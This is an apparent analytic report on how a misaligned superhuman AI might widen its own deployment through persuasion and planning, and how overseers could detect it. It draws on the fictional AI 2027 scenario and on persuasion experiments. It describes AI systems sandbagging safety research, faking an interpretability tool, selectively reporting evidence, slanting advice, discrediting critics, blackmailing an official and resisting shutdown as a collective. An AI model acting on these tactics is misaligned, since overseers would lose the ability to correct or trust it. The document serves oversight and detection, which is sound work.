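# How a superhuman AI could use persuasion and planning to win wider deployment, and how to detect it

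## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. One of its central concerns is loss of control, in which a system more capable than people in most respects pursues aims nobody meant to give it, and people can no longer stop or correct it. Earlier writing on the subject often described such a system breaking out of its datacentre. In another account, the system stays where its developer put it and does good work, and people keep agreeing to use it more.

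The claim is that an AI system with its own goals and superhuman skill at persuasion and planning could come into ever wider use because the people in charge approve each step. In this scenario, the system advises them, and most of its advice is good. It argues for giving it more users, more access and more freedom to act, or arranges for others to argue for this. People stop listening to those who object. By the time anyone with authority wants to reverse these decisions, too much depends on the system. It is hard to judge whether a real decision went this way, since useful products also spread because people approve of them.

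### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most concrete version of the claim. It is a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in April 2025. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and the claim appears in the race ending.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. In the autumn of 2027, its safety team finds circumstantial signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately holding back, and probes of its internal activity detect the topic of deception during tasks that don't involve it. After a memo leaks, Congress issues subpoenas and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company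 leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem.

The story never shows Agent-4 lobbying for that vote. People make the arguments, under pressure from a rival, and an overseer looking for evidence that the system influenced the decision might find none.

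Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and secretly builds it to serve Agent-4's ends. The lobbying begins when OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November 2027. With the company's email and chat messages to learn from, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee halt. Evidence that would earn the committee's trust appears quickly and is well polished, and the committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy. By December, powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but they have little evidence beyond a pattern in its advice, which seems to play down arguments for actions against its own interests. After years of false alarms about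 AI, they end up "ignored and discredited". OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Agent-5 also convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, so they put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and rapidly deploy it in the military. The story ends in 2030 with an AI takeover.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and presents the result as its writers' best guess but also as one of many possible futures. They compare writing the later part to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They considered 2027 the single most likely date, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The technical predictions have since been partially checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at roughly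 65% of the pace in the story, and they raised that to about 75% in July 2026. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Those figures concern how soon such systems arrive and have no bearing on whether a committee would behave as the fictional one does, which is what matters for the claim. The group also has a position in the policy debate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it later proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every mental task) until 2040, and that Vice President Vance had read the original scenario.

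### The terms

A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Saying that a system "wants" a result is shorthand for saying that it selects actions that tend to bring that result about, and selects different ones when circumstances change. Developers train current systems rather than programming goals into them, and must infer those goals from behavior, so a system can pass its tests and still have learned goals they did not intend. In *AI 2027*, the training process rewards claims that look honest, because outside a narrow, checkable domain it cannot distinguish them from claims that are honest. A system can also be misaligned without scheming against anyone, like Agent-3, an earlier model in the story that flatters its users and covers up failures. Agent-4, by contrast, represents its aims as different from the company's and works against the company.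 The claim concerns systems like Agent-4, although a system that only flatters its users might also win wider use without planning to.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines it more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, and does not require intent. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe, through long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient, although Google had not intended this. This report also leaves intent out of its definition, so that an overseer can look for an effect on a decision without first having to settle what an AI system was trying to do.

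*Superhuman persuasion* means persuading better than the best humans at the same task. It does not mean being able to convince anyone of anything. *AI 2027* deliberately leaves that power out of its plot, which its authors think would work with an ordinary lobbyist's skill. Researchers have since measured the more modest ability, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems now persuade better than expert humans in text.

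*Manipulation* is influence that works by deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness. The word does not cover every way an AI could win wider deployment, as two details of the race ending show. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading the internal workings of AI models. The tool gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports the model's thoughts as benign, which is deception. Later, before the public release, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment is acceptably safe) shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. This is true, according to a footnote, but it does not address the danger, which comes from Agent-5's own aims rather than those of its users. An overseer who checked only for false statements would reject the tool and accept the safety case, though both helped to widen the system's use.

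*Strategic planning* means choosing and ordering actions over a long period to reach a goal, allowing for how others will respond. Much of Agent-5's planning is restraint. It mostly follows the rules, and does something like blackmailing a stubborn official only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

*Deployment* is putting an AI system to use, whether inside its developer, with selected customers, in government or with the public. OpenBrain uses a narrower definition. It has agreed to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but counts only external release as deployment, so the institute hears nothing about Agent-3 while 200,000 copies of it are at work inside the company. A *deployment decision* is a choice by people with authority to give a system more users, more access or more freedom to act. A decision to keep using a system under suspicion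 deserves the same scrutiny, even if, like the 6–4 vote on Agent-4, it gives the system no new users, access or freedom to act.

### Why a misaligned system would seek wider use

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems cannot prove any while it is off, so staying on serves that goal. More computers would let it prove more theorems, so acquiring them does too. Neither step requires a fear of death or a love of power, and the same reasoning applies to almost any open-ended goal. Omohundro described the resulting tendencies as drives to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and concluded that designers would have to take care to keep such systems from doing harm.

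Wider deployment serves both drives. It gives the system more computing power, data and access, and it makes shutdown harder, because more people would lose from it. The argument applies only if the system pursues an aim that outlasts its current task and, when planning, takes into account how its own deployment affects that aim. Many useful systems may not meet these conditions, and the argument does not show that any particular system does. It is also not obvious where to look for these drives. In *AI 2027*, a test of how a single copy of Agent-4 reacts to shutdown would find nothing wrong, because single copies are shut down all the time in ordinary work and do not resist it. The collective of copies, however, seeks to preserve itself and expand, much as corporations and bureaucracies do.

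A superhuman AI might have reason to seek consent even if it could take what it wants. AI 2027 considers escape and judges it a bad option for the AI. Somebody would eventually notice, whereas a system that stays put and appears trustworthy gets more responsibility, including, for Agent-4, the job of designing its successor. The scenario also considers an open coup. Agent-5 could plausibly stage one, but people could probably still shut it down, and an AI that values reliability over speed loses little by waiting a few years. Permission also gives the AI lawful use of datacentres and budgets that an escaped copy would have to steal and then defend.

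The paper does not treat this as settled, and gives reasons why a misaligned system might still try to escape. The system might find it hard to make its successor share its aims. Getting caught might do it little harm if the race made the developer's response hasty. Copies outside the datacentre could also act without waiting for approval. A system facing replacement within weeks would have less reason to wait for consent. Developers therefore need security against escape even if their rules for approval are careful.

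### Who can say no

Deployment usually widens by steps, and different people can refuse at each one.

| Step | Who can refuse | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | The company's leadership and board; the government, if it has secured a say | A joint committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and later gives Agent-5 more autonomy |
| Selected outsiders | The developer; each customer, for itself | Senior legislators, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5 |
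| Government and military operations | Heads of agencies, commanders, and whoever controls contracts and budgets | Commanders accept Agent-5 despite their discomfort at removing humans from the loop |
| The public | The developer; a regulator, where the law gives it the power; each user, for himself or herself | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 after a safety case |

The order of these steps varies, and a developer may release a weaker model to the public while keeping a stronger one for its own staff. Internal use is the step at which the fewest outsiders know there is a decision to make. The right to refuse can also give people less control than it seems to. In the story, external evaluators receive one public model, Agent-3-mini, a week before its release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, but the release goes ahead. Officials can decline to use Agent-5, but rivals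 who do use it outperform them.

Real developers describe a similar bind. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The leaders of such a company still have the formal power to refuse at the first step, but it would be a mistake to count on them to use it while a competitor is close behind.

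### Earlier worries about AI that can only talk

The worry that an AI system could get its way by talking is decades old. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Under that condition, people would already be relying on the machine's own advice about how to control it. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quoted Good and then argued against a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge compared confinement to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

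Yudkowsky (2002) turned the argument into a game, the AI-box experiment. One person plays a confined AI, another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, staking $10 and then $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. The players keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal. The rules also make the game a poor model of a deployment decision. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends, and the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily frees it; accepting a blueprint that the AI could use to escape does not count. Real approvals tend to involve several people and to come in small grants of access, none of which looks like releasing the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a closer variant for the future, in which the AI can talk secretly to any member of a committee, and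 that member may report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely.

Later work dealt with the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found in *Thinking inside the box* that even this narrow design poses considerable problems of control. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) judged oracles strictly safer than AI systems that can act freely, but warned that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may simply become dependent on the answers. People can become dependent without being tricked, and this risk applies directly to AI systems that are already used in workplaces and are not confined.

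### The questions for an overseer

Someone who has to judge a real deployment decision can break the claim into questions and answer them in order. What steps could a system take to widen its own deployment, and which of them would be visible? How well do AI systems persuade, and how well do they stick to a plan over weeks and months? Neither skill matters much if nobody follows the system's advice, so how much do people rely on that advice without checking it? Does the advice favour the system's own wider use? Why does discrediting critics work, and who or what is behind an attack on a particular critic? Did the system influence the decision under review? Who should have the power to approve wider deployment, and on what evidence? How much of the claim does the evidence support so far?

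## Tracing how an AI system could widen its own deployment

An AI system that relied on consent to widen its deployment would have to turn good work into an approval, and that approval into the next one. It could do this in five steps. First, it earns trust by doing useful work. Second, it comes to select much of the evidence that decision-makers see. Third, it slants its advice on the few questions that affect its own use. Fourth, it argues for wider use with reasons people already accept, such as a race with a rival. Fifth, it gains users and access from each approval, which make the next one easier to get.

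Much of this also happens when people adopt a good product for good reasons, as the Pentagon's recent experience shows. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June. In September the department expanded the platform beyond Google's Gemini and gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Later that month, Graham (2026) reported that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This rapid growth went through approval, and it happened because the department's human leaders ordered it.

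### Useful work earns trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) argues that users will usually benefit from believing an AI, so it is wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In one imagined case, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the damage. The next time the AI objects to something, the politician listens.

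Trust helps the system expand only if people see good results from its work and then trust it on questions where they can't see the results. The good results do little to justify that second step. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 mostly does its tasks as instructed, in part because people would notice if it stopped being useful and would train that behavior away. A misaligned system could therefore build the same record on infrastructure bills as a well-behaved one, so the record is poor evidence of the system's aims, even though it is good evidence of its competence.

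An organisation could break this link by keeping a separate track record for each subject, and by not counting success elsewhere in favour of the system's advice about its own deployment. This is hard, since hardly anyone treats a trusted colleague that way. Permissions also tend to grow without anyone deciding that they should. *AI 2027* describes, in a footnote, a scenario in which most people at first refuse to let AI agents buy things unsupervised, but within a few years automatic approval of small purchases is normal. An overseer can check whether someone tested each new use or whether people allowed it because nothing had gone wrong with the old one. Overseers can also track reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the system's advice without independent checking.

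### The system selects the evidence

Decision-makers rarely watch an AI system at work. They read reports, which AI systems increasingly write. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to generate reports to Congress. Whatever their subject, these reports bring AI-written text to the legislators who oversee the department.

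The system could persuade people without lying. Rushing suspects that this kind of persuasion often works by highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence. For example, the system could summarise a critic's memo uncharitably, or give a user who asks for the case against a proposal the weakest version of that case.

Developers already use their models to help test those same models. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation. The company disclosed this in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests) and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* credits Anthropic with unusual candour but argues that the company left the problem unresolved. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system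 card* raises a related worry that the AI evaluators' agreement about that later model may reflect shared assumptions, since they came largely from its own family. Neither critique shows that a model distorted a result.

An AI system could also overstate its results without planning to win wider deployment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. If a system with those habits reported on its own pilot project, it would make the results look better to decision-makers than they were, even if it had no stake in the decision.

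This link holds only while decision-makers get the facts solely through the system. A few people who read the raw logs, or testers who work without the system, could be enough to break it. Rushing proposes using AI systems with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies, and not giving copies across a government a large shared memory that they could use to coordinate. A second system helps only if it has some reason to expose the first and can see the same material.

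Who runs the tests also matters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration routed voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body. The Trump administration has brought testing for national security uses in-house and made assurance a term of the contract. An agency that runs its own tests doesn't have to take the vendor's word for the results. But it is also the customer waiting for the product, so it may not look hard for reasons to reject it.

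An overseer can look for signs of selective reporting, such as a failed test that appears in the logs but not in the summary, or an objection that reached the office but was left out of the briefing. Explanations that no outside expert can follow are another warning sign. When people ask Agent-4 about suspicious parts of its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations.

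Even a complete approval file may not show whether a system is misaligned. After reading an Anthropic system card, nostalgebraist wondered in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether the company would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. nostalgebraist is less worried about such deception than most people who discuss it, and trusts Anthropic's judgement of the model partly from having used it. An overseer can still ask the same question about every item in the file. If a misaligned system and a well-behaved one are equally likely to produce a test result, that result should not change anyone's estimate of which one produced it.

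### The advice leans where the system's own use is at stake

Suppose an AI adviser answers 1,000 questions in three months, and 20 of them relate to its own use. It could slant its answers to all 20 and still answer honestly 98% of the time. Its overall accuracy would barely change, and users who judged it by their own experience would be right to call it reliable.

This report uses *tilt* to mean a systematic lean in a system's advice towards AI, its developer or its own wider use, whatever the cause. To produce a tilt deliberately, a system would have to recognise which questions could affect its deployment. Many of these won't mention deployment. They might be about an auditor's budget, whether to choose a rival's product or whether to promote a sceptical official. The system would also have to keep the tilt slight enough for each answer to pass as a reasonable opinion.

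In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 combines this with ordinary political brokering. It mentions to one official that a senator is interested in some measure and might support the official's agenda if the official worked with her. Human aides do this every day, but an aide to one official isn't usually the senator's trusted adviser too, while Agent-5 advises most senior people in the government. An overseer who finds that one system has been carrying offers between officials should want to know which of those offers affected the system's own use.

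A conflict-of-interest rule could bar the system from advising on its own deployment, but it would miss most questions that bear on deployment indirectly. Advisers with no stake in the answer could handle more of these questions, but they cost more. Developers might also train their models to give fixed answers on the most delicate subjects, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. This would stop a system from lobbying openly on those subjects, but the fixed answers would reflect the developer's interests, and the overseer would lose a chance to learn what the system would otherwise have said.

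Detecting a bias toward wider AI deployment requires comparing many similar answers, and even then the pattern won't identify its cause. A misaligned system might favor deployment deliberately, but training text full of enthusiasm for AI could produce the same bias. So could a developer's preferences. In *AI 2027*, for example, the earlier and mostly well-behaved model Agent-2 keeps to its company's party line wherever there is one.

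### The argument is one that people already accept

A system could argue for its own expansion using a case that people already make. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told senior leaders to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Graham reported that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

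Serious people argue both for and against racing to develop AI. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a debate in which one team held that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk, and that it was better to have an imperfect strategy now than to wait for a perfect one. Both teams agreed that faster development was crucial, but they disagreed over whether rapid acceleration made the country safer or would lead to escalation. Because so many people already make the race argument, an overseer who hears it in a meeting can infer almost nothing about whether an AI system introduced it.

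An overseer can learn more by checking whether the argument changes when the facts do. When the committee in *AI 2027* votes to keep using Agent-4, the Chinese company is two months behind. A month later it is three months behind, and China is offering unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. Company leaders still recommend continuing, but now they ask the President why anyone would stop while winning. An overseer can ask people who cite the race as a reason to continue how large a lead, or what evidence about the rival, would persuade them to pause. If they can't name any, they probably hold their view for some other reason.

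This link works only if the reason for wider deployment is plausible and its factual premises are hard to check. Claims about a rival's secret progress meet both conditions. Agent-5 warns about China's new weapons, for example, and the Chinese systems in Beijing make the same argument about America. An estimate of the rival's position from sources the system hasn't touched would weaken the system's influence, and a verified agreement with the rival would remove much of the reason for wider deployment. An overseer can also check whether officials made the argument before they had access to the system. If they did, they didn't get it from the system, although it may since have given them new facts to support it.

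*AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, which makes both the race and the advice simpler than they are likely to be. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, gives that company two strong domestic competitors, each only a month behind. The competitors add another reason to hurry, but they also give officials other AI systems to consult, whose makers would profit from exposing a rival's faults.

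### Each approval makes the next one easier

Some of the users who would lose from a shutdown will speak up for the system, and more access gives it more information about the people who decide whether to keep it. *AI 2027* compares a senior official's prospect of losing Agent-5 to having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend at the same time. An official in that position can still vote to withdraw the system, but doing so would now mean a serious personal loss.

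Institutions can build this loop themselves. Under Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon measures how much its AI systems are used and what they contribute to missions, and it bases future funding mainly on those figures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. The department aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. The department also wants to speed up testing. In a speech that month, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and listed test and evaluation among the barriers, according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

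Under these rules, a misaligned system would get more resources by being popular with its users, without needing to lobby for them. But someone could easily mistake ordinary policy like this for AI influence, though Hegseth gave his reasons in writing and many people share them.

The loop depends on earlier approvals counting in favour of later ones, and on the system becoming harder to remove as its use grows. It would be weaker if approvals expired unless someone renewed them, and if staff regularly practised working without the system. Some signs of the loop are easy to find in documents. For example, a proposal for wider access may cite the number of existing users as though popularity were evidence of safety. Another sign is that nobody in an office can explain how its work would get done if the system were switched off.

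Any successful technology in a competitive setting produces trust in a useful product, a popular case for speed, and growth that feeds on itself, so an overseer who finds these learns little about the AI system. Selectively reported evidence and slanted advice are more informative, although careless reporting and ordinary training can also produce them. It makes sense for overseers to spend most of their effort on these two signs, and to use the other steps toward wider deployment to judge how much damage slanted advice or a one-sided report could do.

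### How persuasive the system would have to be

People who consider this route plausible disagree about how much persuasive skill it requires. *AI 2027* gives the lowest estimate, the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee in its scenario is easy to convince because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. Officials are also thinking about voters, jobs and the opposition party, so few spend much time on whether to trust the AI advising them.

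But comparing Agent-5 to a typical lobbyist leaves out most of its advantages. It gives better advice than anyone else, responds faster to events, knows the company's internal messages and talks to most of the people who matter. A human lobbyist with average skill and access loses regularly, often to a lobbyist for the other side. The scenario therefore supports the narrower conclusion that average persuasive skill might be enough for a system with extraordinary competence and access.

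A higher threshold would be persuasion slightly better than the best humans manage, applied to a few well-placed people. The head of an AI company is the obvious first target, since such people tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, to favour what they have built. The system could then reach hundreds of millions of users through the company's products. Believers in this route point to men like Lenin, who set out their ambitions in writing years before they took power. An AI could support several such people at once and wait for a crisis. Sceptics answer that societies adapt to new forms of manipulation and that these leaders owed a great deal to circumstances they could not have arranged. The historical examples also leave out the many who failed. The sceptics may well be right about seizing a country, but getting a committee to extend a pilot project is so much easier that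 their objections give little reason to think an AI would fail to win wider deployment.

Probably no AI system could make a person do whatever it chose through words alone. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and a system confined to a single text channel has a similar handicap. Much human persuasion also depends on offering something in return, as when an employer offers money or a friend offers company. Famous demagogues had posters on every street corner as well as a gift for speaking. The upper limit is more plausibly a system about as persuasive as the most charismatic leaders in history that talks to a great many people at once and tailors its message to each. Even tailoring may add little if people fall into a hundred or so types that advertisers can already reach.

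Most of these limits come from confinement, so deployment removes them. The system can reach more people through new users, learn what each reader cares about from files it can access, and give officials something they value by managing a budget well. Its power to persuade therefore depends partly on what people have already approved. This is a reason to be strictest about the early steps, when people still lose little by refusing.

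Rushing emphasises trust and control of information more than eloquence. It argues that a powerful system could get most people to believe something a little outside accepted opinion, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. Many influences on belief would favour the system: it has been useful before, colleagues consult it too, it repeats its claims, and it can present a request as good for the listener's career. The main obstacle is the listener's willingness to check its claims, which busy officials may not have time to do.

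Rushing's argument is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that training fails to make systems do what their developers want, that different systems collude, and that nobody has put countermeasures in place. Rushing then answers three objections. The first, that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to matter, looks weak after GenAI.mil. The second is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests, but accepting a proposal for wider use rarely requires that. The third, that the truth will win out, is harder to dismiss. Rushing's counterexample is the tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe, but they had money at stake in that belief, and the truth did eventually prevail. That took decades, however, and a correction may come too late to change the decision if an organisation already depends on the system.

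A commenter on the post disputed that persuasion was the right name for the problem. The commenter argued that human technical advisers are often misaligned too, exaggerating the threats their own field studies or bringing political biases to their work. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, and democracies have survived. In the commenter's view, AI advisers would be much more dangerous only if decision-makers could no longer follow the issues, even with help from opposing advisers, and had to defer on nearly everything.

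Rushing replied that the systems in question would outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, and that even these might not need exceptional persuasive skill. A human adviser influences a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether the advice is true and what the adviser stands to gain. An AI that also summarises their documents and conversations would do part of that judging for them. The commenter agreed that the temptation to defer to such systems would probably be strong, but still thought it odd to call this persuasion.

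By the end the two disagreed mainly about which word to use, but that choice affects what an overseer would do. If the danger is skilled persuasion, a developer can measure it and train the model to do less of it. That training would achieve little if the danger is deference, because officials would follow even a dull memo from an adviser they trusted. Protection then has to come from people who understand the decision well enough to reject the advice. The comparison with human experts is also weak in one respect, because ten officials who consult the same model all hear the same biases, whereas the biases of ten human advisers would partly cancel out.

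### A small push on a ten-member committee

Some arithmetic shows why modest influence could matter. Take a committee of ten that needs six votes to approve wider deployment. If each member votes yes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of approval is

$$P(\text{approval}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{10-k}$$

With $p = 0.45$, so that every member leans slightly against the proposal, this comes to 26%. Raising each member's probability to 0.55 raises the chance of approval to 50%. A shift of 10 percentage points per member therefore adds 24 points to the chance of approval, and it could happen without any member noticing that their view had changed. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

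| The committee | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Ten independent members, each at 0.45 | 26% |
| Ten independent members, each at 0.55 | 50% |
| Two members follow the system's advice to approve; eight stay at 0.45 | 52% |
| Three members follow it; seven stay at 0.45 | 68% |
| All ten always vote alike, with probability 0.45 | 45% |
| All ten always vote alike, with probability 0.55 | 55% |
| Ten members at 0.45, who vote afresh on the proposal up to three times | 60% |

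Two members who simply defer to the system have about the same effect as slightly persuading all ten, which illustrates the dispute over persuasion and deference. An overseer's interviews might identify two members who never question the system's recommendations, but would be much less likely to detect a slight shift across all ten.

Independence is a strong assumption, because real members talk to each other, follow the chair and read the same briefing. If they all always vote alike, the push raises the chance of approval by only 10 points rather than 24, but the committee is then no better a check than a single member, and the chance of approval is already 45% before the push. Most real committees would fall between these extremes.

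Persistence can raise a proposal's chance of approval more than persuasion can. If a rejected proposal can be resubmitted twice, its chance of passing rises from 26% to 60%, even if nobody changes their mind. This treats each vote as independent, so 60% is too high for most committees, where members who voted no in March will probably remember why in April. Still, an overseer who looks only at the meeting that approved the proposal could miss the earlier rejections and who kept bringing it back.

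The push in this example is a change in the probability of a yes vote, whereas persuasion studies usually report how far people move on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. A move of ten points on that scale does not mean a rise of 0.10 in the probability of voting yes. A committee member who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed and will very likely vote no, while one who goes from 46 to 56 may have changed sides. The effect of a given shift on the vote depends on how many members are close to the middle and how much they vote on their own opinions rather than, say, the wishes of whoever appointed them.

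## Measuring how well AI systems persuade

Most experiments on AI persuasion share one design. Volunteers rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposal for British government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer assigns each of them at random to a group. People in a treatment group talk with a persuader, human or AI, who argues for a position that the researchers have chosen. People in the control group talk about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

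$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average rating after the conversation, with higher numbers closer to the persuader's position. Suppose both groups start at 40, the treatment group finishes at 55 and the control group at 42. The effect is 13 percentage points rather than 15, because people who heard no argument moved by 2 points anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the conversation is the likely cause of any later difference too large for chance to explain.

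An effect of 13 points is an average, so everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of the group might have moved by 52 and the rest not at all. Those two cases could have very different consequences for a committee that needs six votes. The design also guarantees that the conversation happens, whereas people outside an experiment may never raise the subject.

### AI against expert persuaders

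*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four studies covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in the three studies of opinion they told the models to argue with facts and evidence. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 people selected through a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The experts had time to research their issues and competed for bonuses of £1,000. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine.

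In the first two studies, a conversation with AI shifted people's views by about 14 points, and AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. Its lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 when they are compared only with the AI systems in their own study. Its lead over the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, was 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the class of persuader. These results meet this report's definition of superhuman persuasion, at least for typed conversations between strangers.

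The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching. Forty-three of the debaters returned to practise with a tool that simulated debates against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The comparable gap had been 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped, but the debaters who returned may also have been more motivated than those who didn't.

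The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally the AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct the running average. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version.

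An overseer shouldn't take much comfort from that tie, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and few offices would make their AI wait 90 seconds before answering. But the experiment also handicapped the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose everything on the spot. Committee members, by contrast, often work from papers written over days or weeks. An AI's typing speed would matter much less against a human who could hand over a prepared memo, so I would expect its measured lead to shrink in that setting.

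The fourth study measured how much people donated. Eighteen canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what a donation achieves. Afterwards each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. (The June version put the lead at 10.8, according to Clark.) By either figure, AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions, but the sums are tiny, and the canvassers had to type, without the voice and physical presence they may normally rely on.

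### Why more claims persuade more people

The best available explanation for AI's lead is that it puts more information into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law requires. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Listeners' ratings fit this account. They thought the slowed AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

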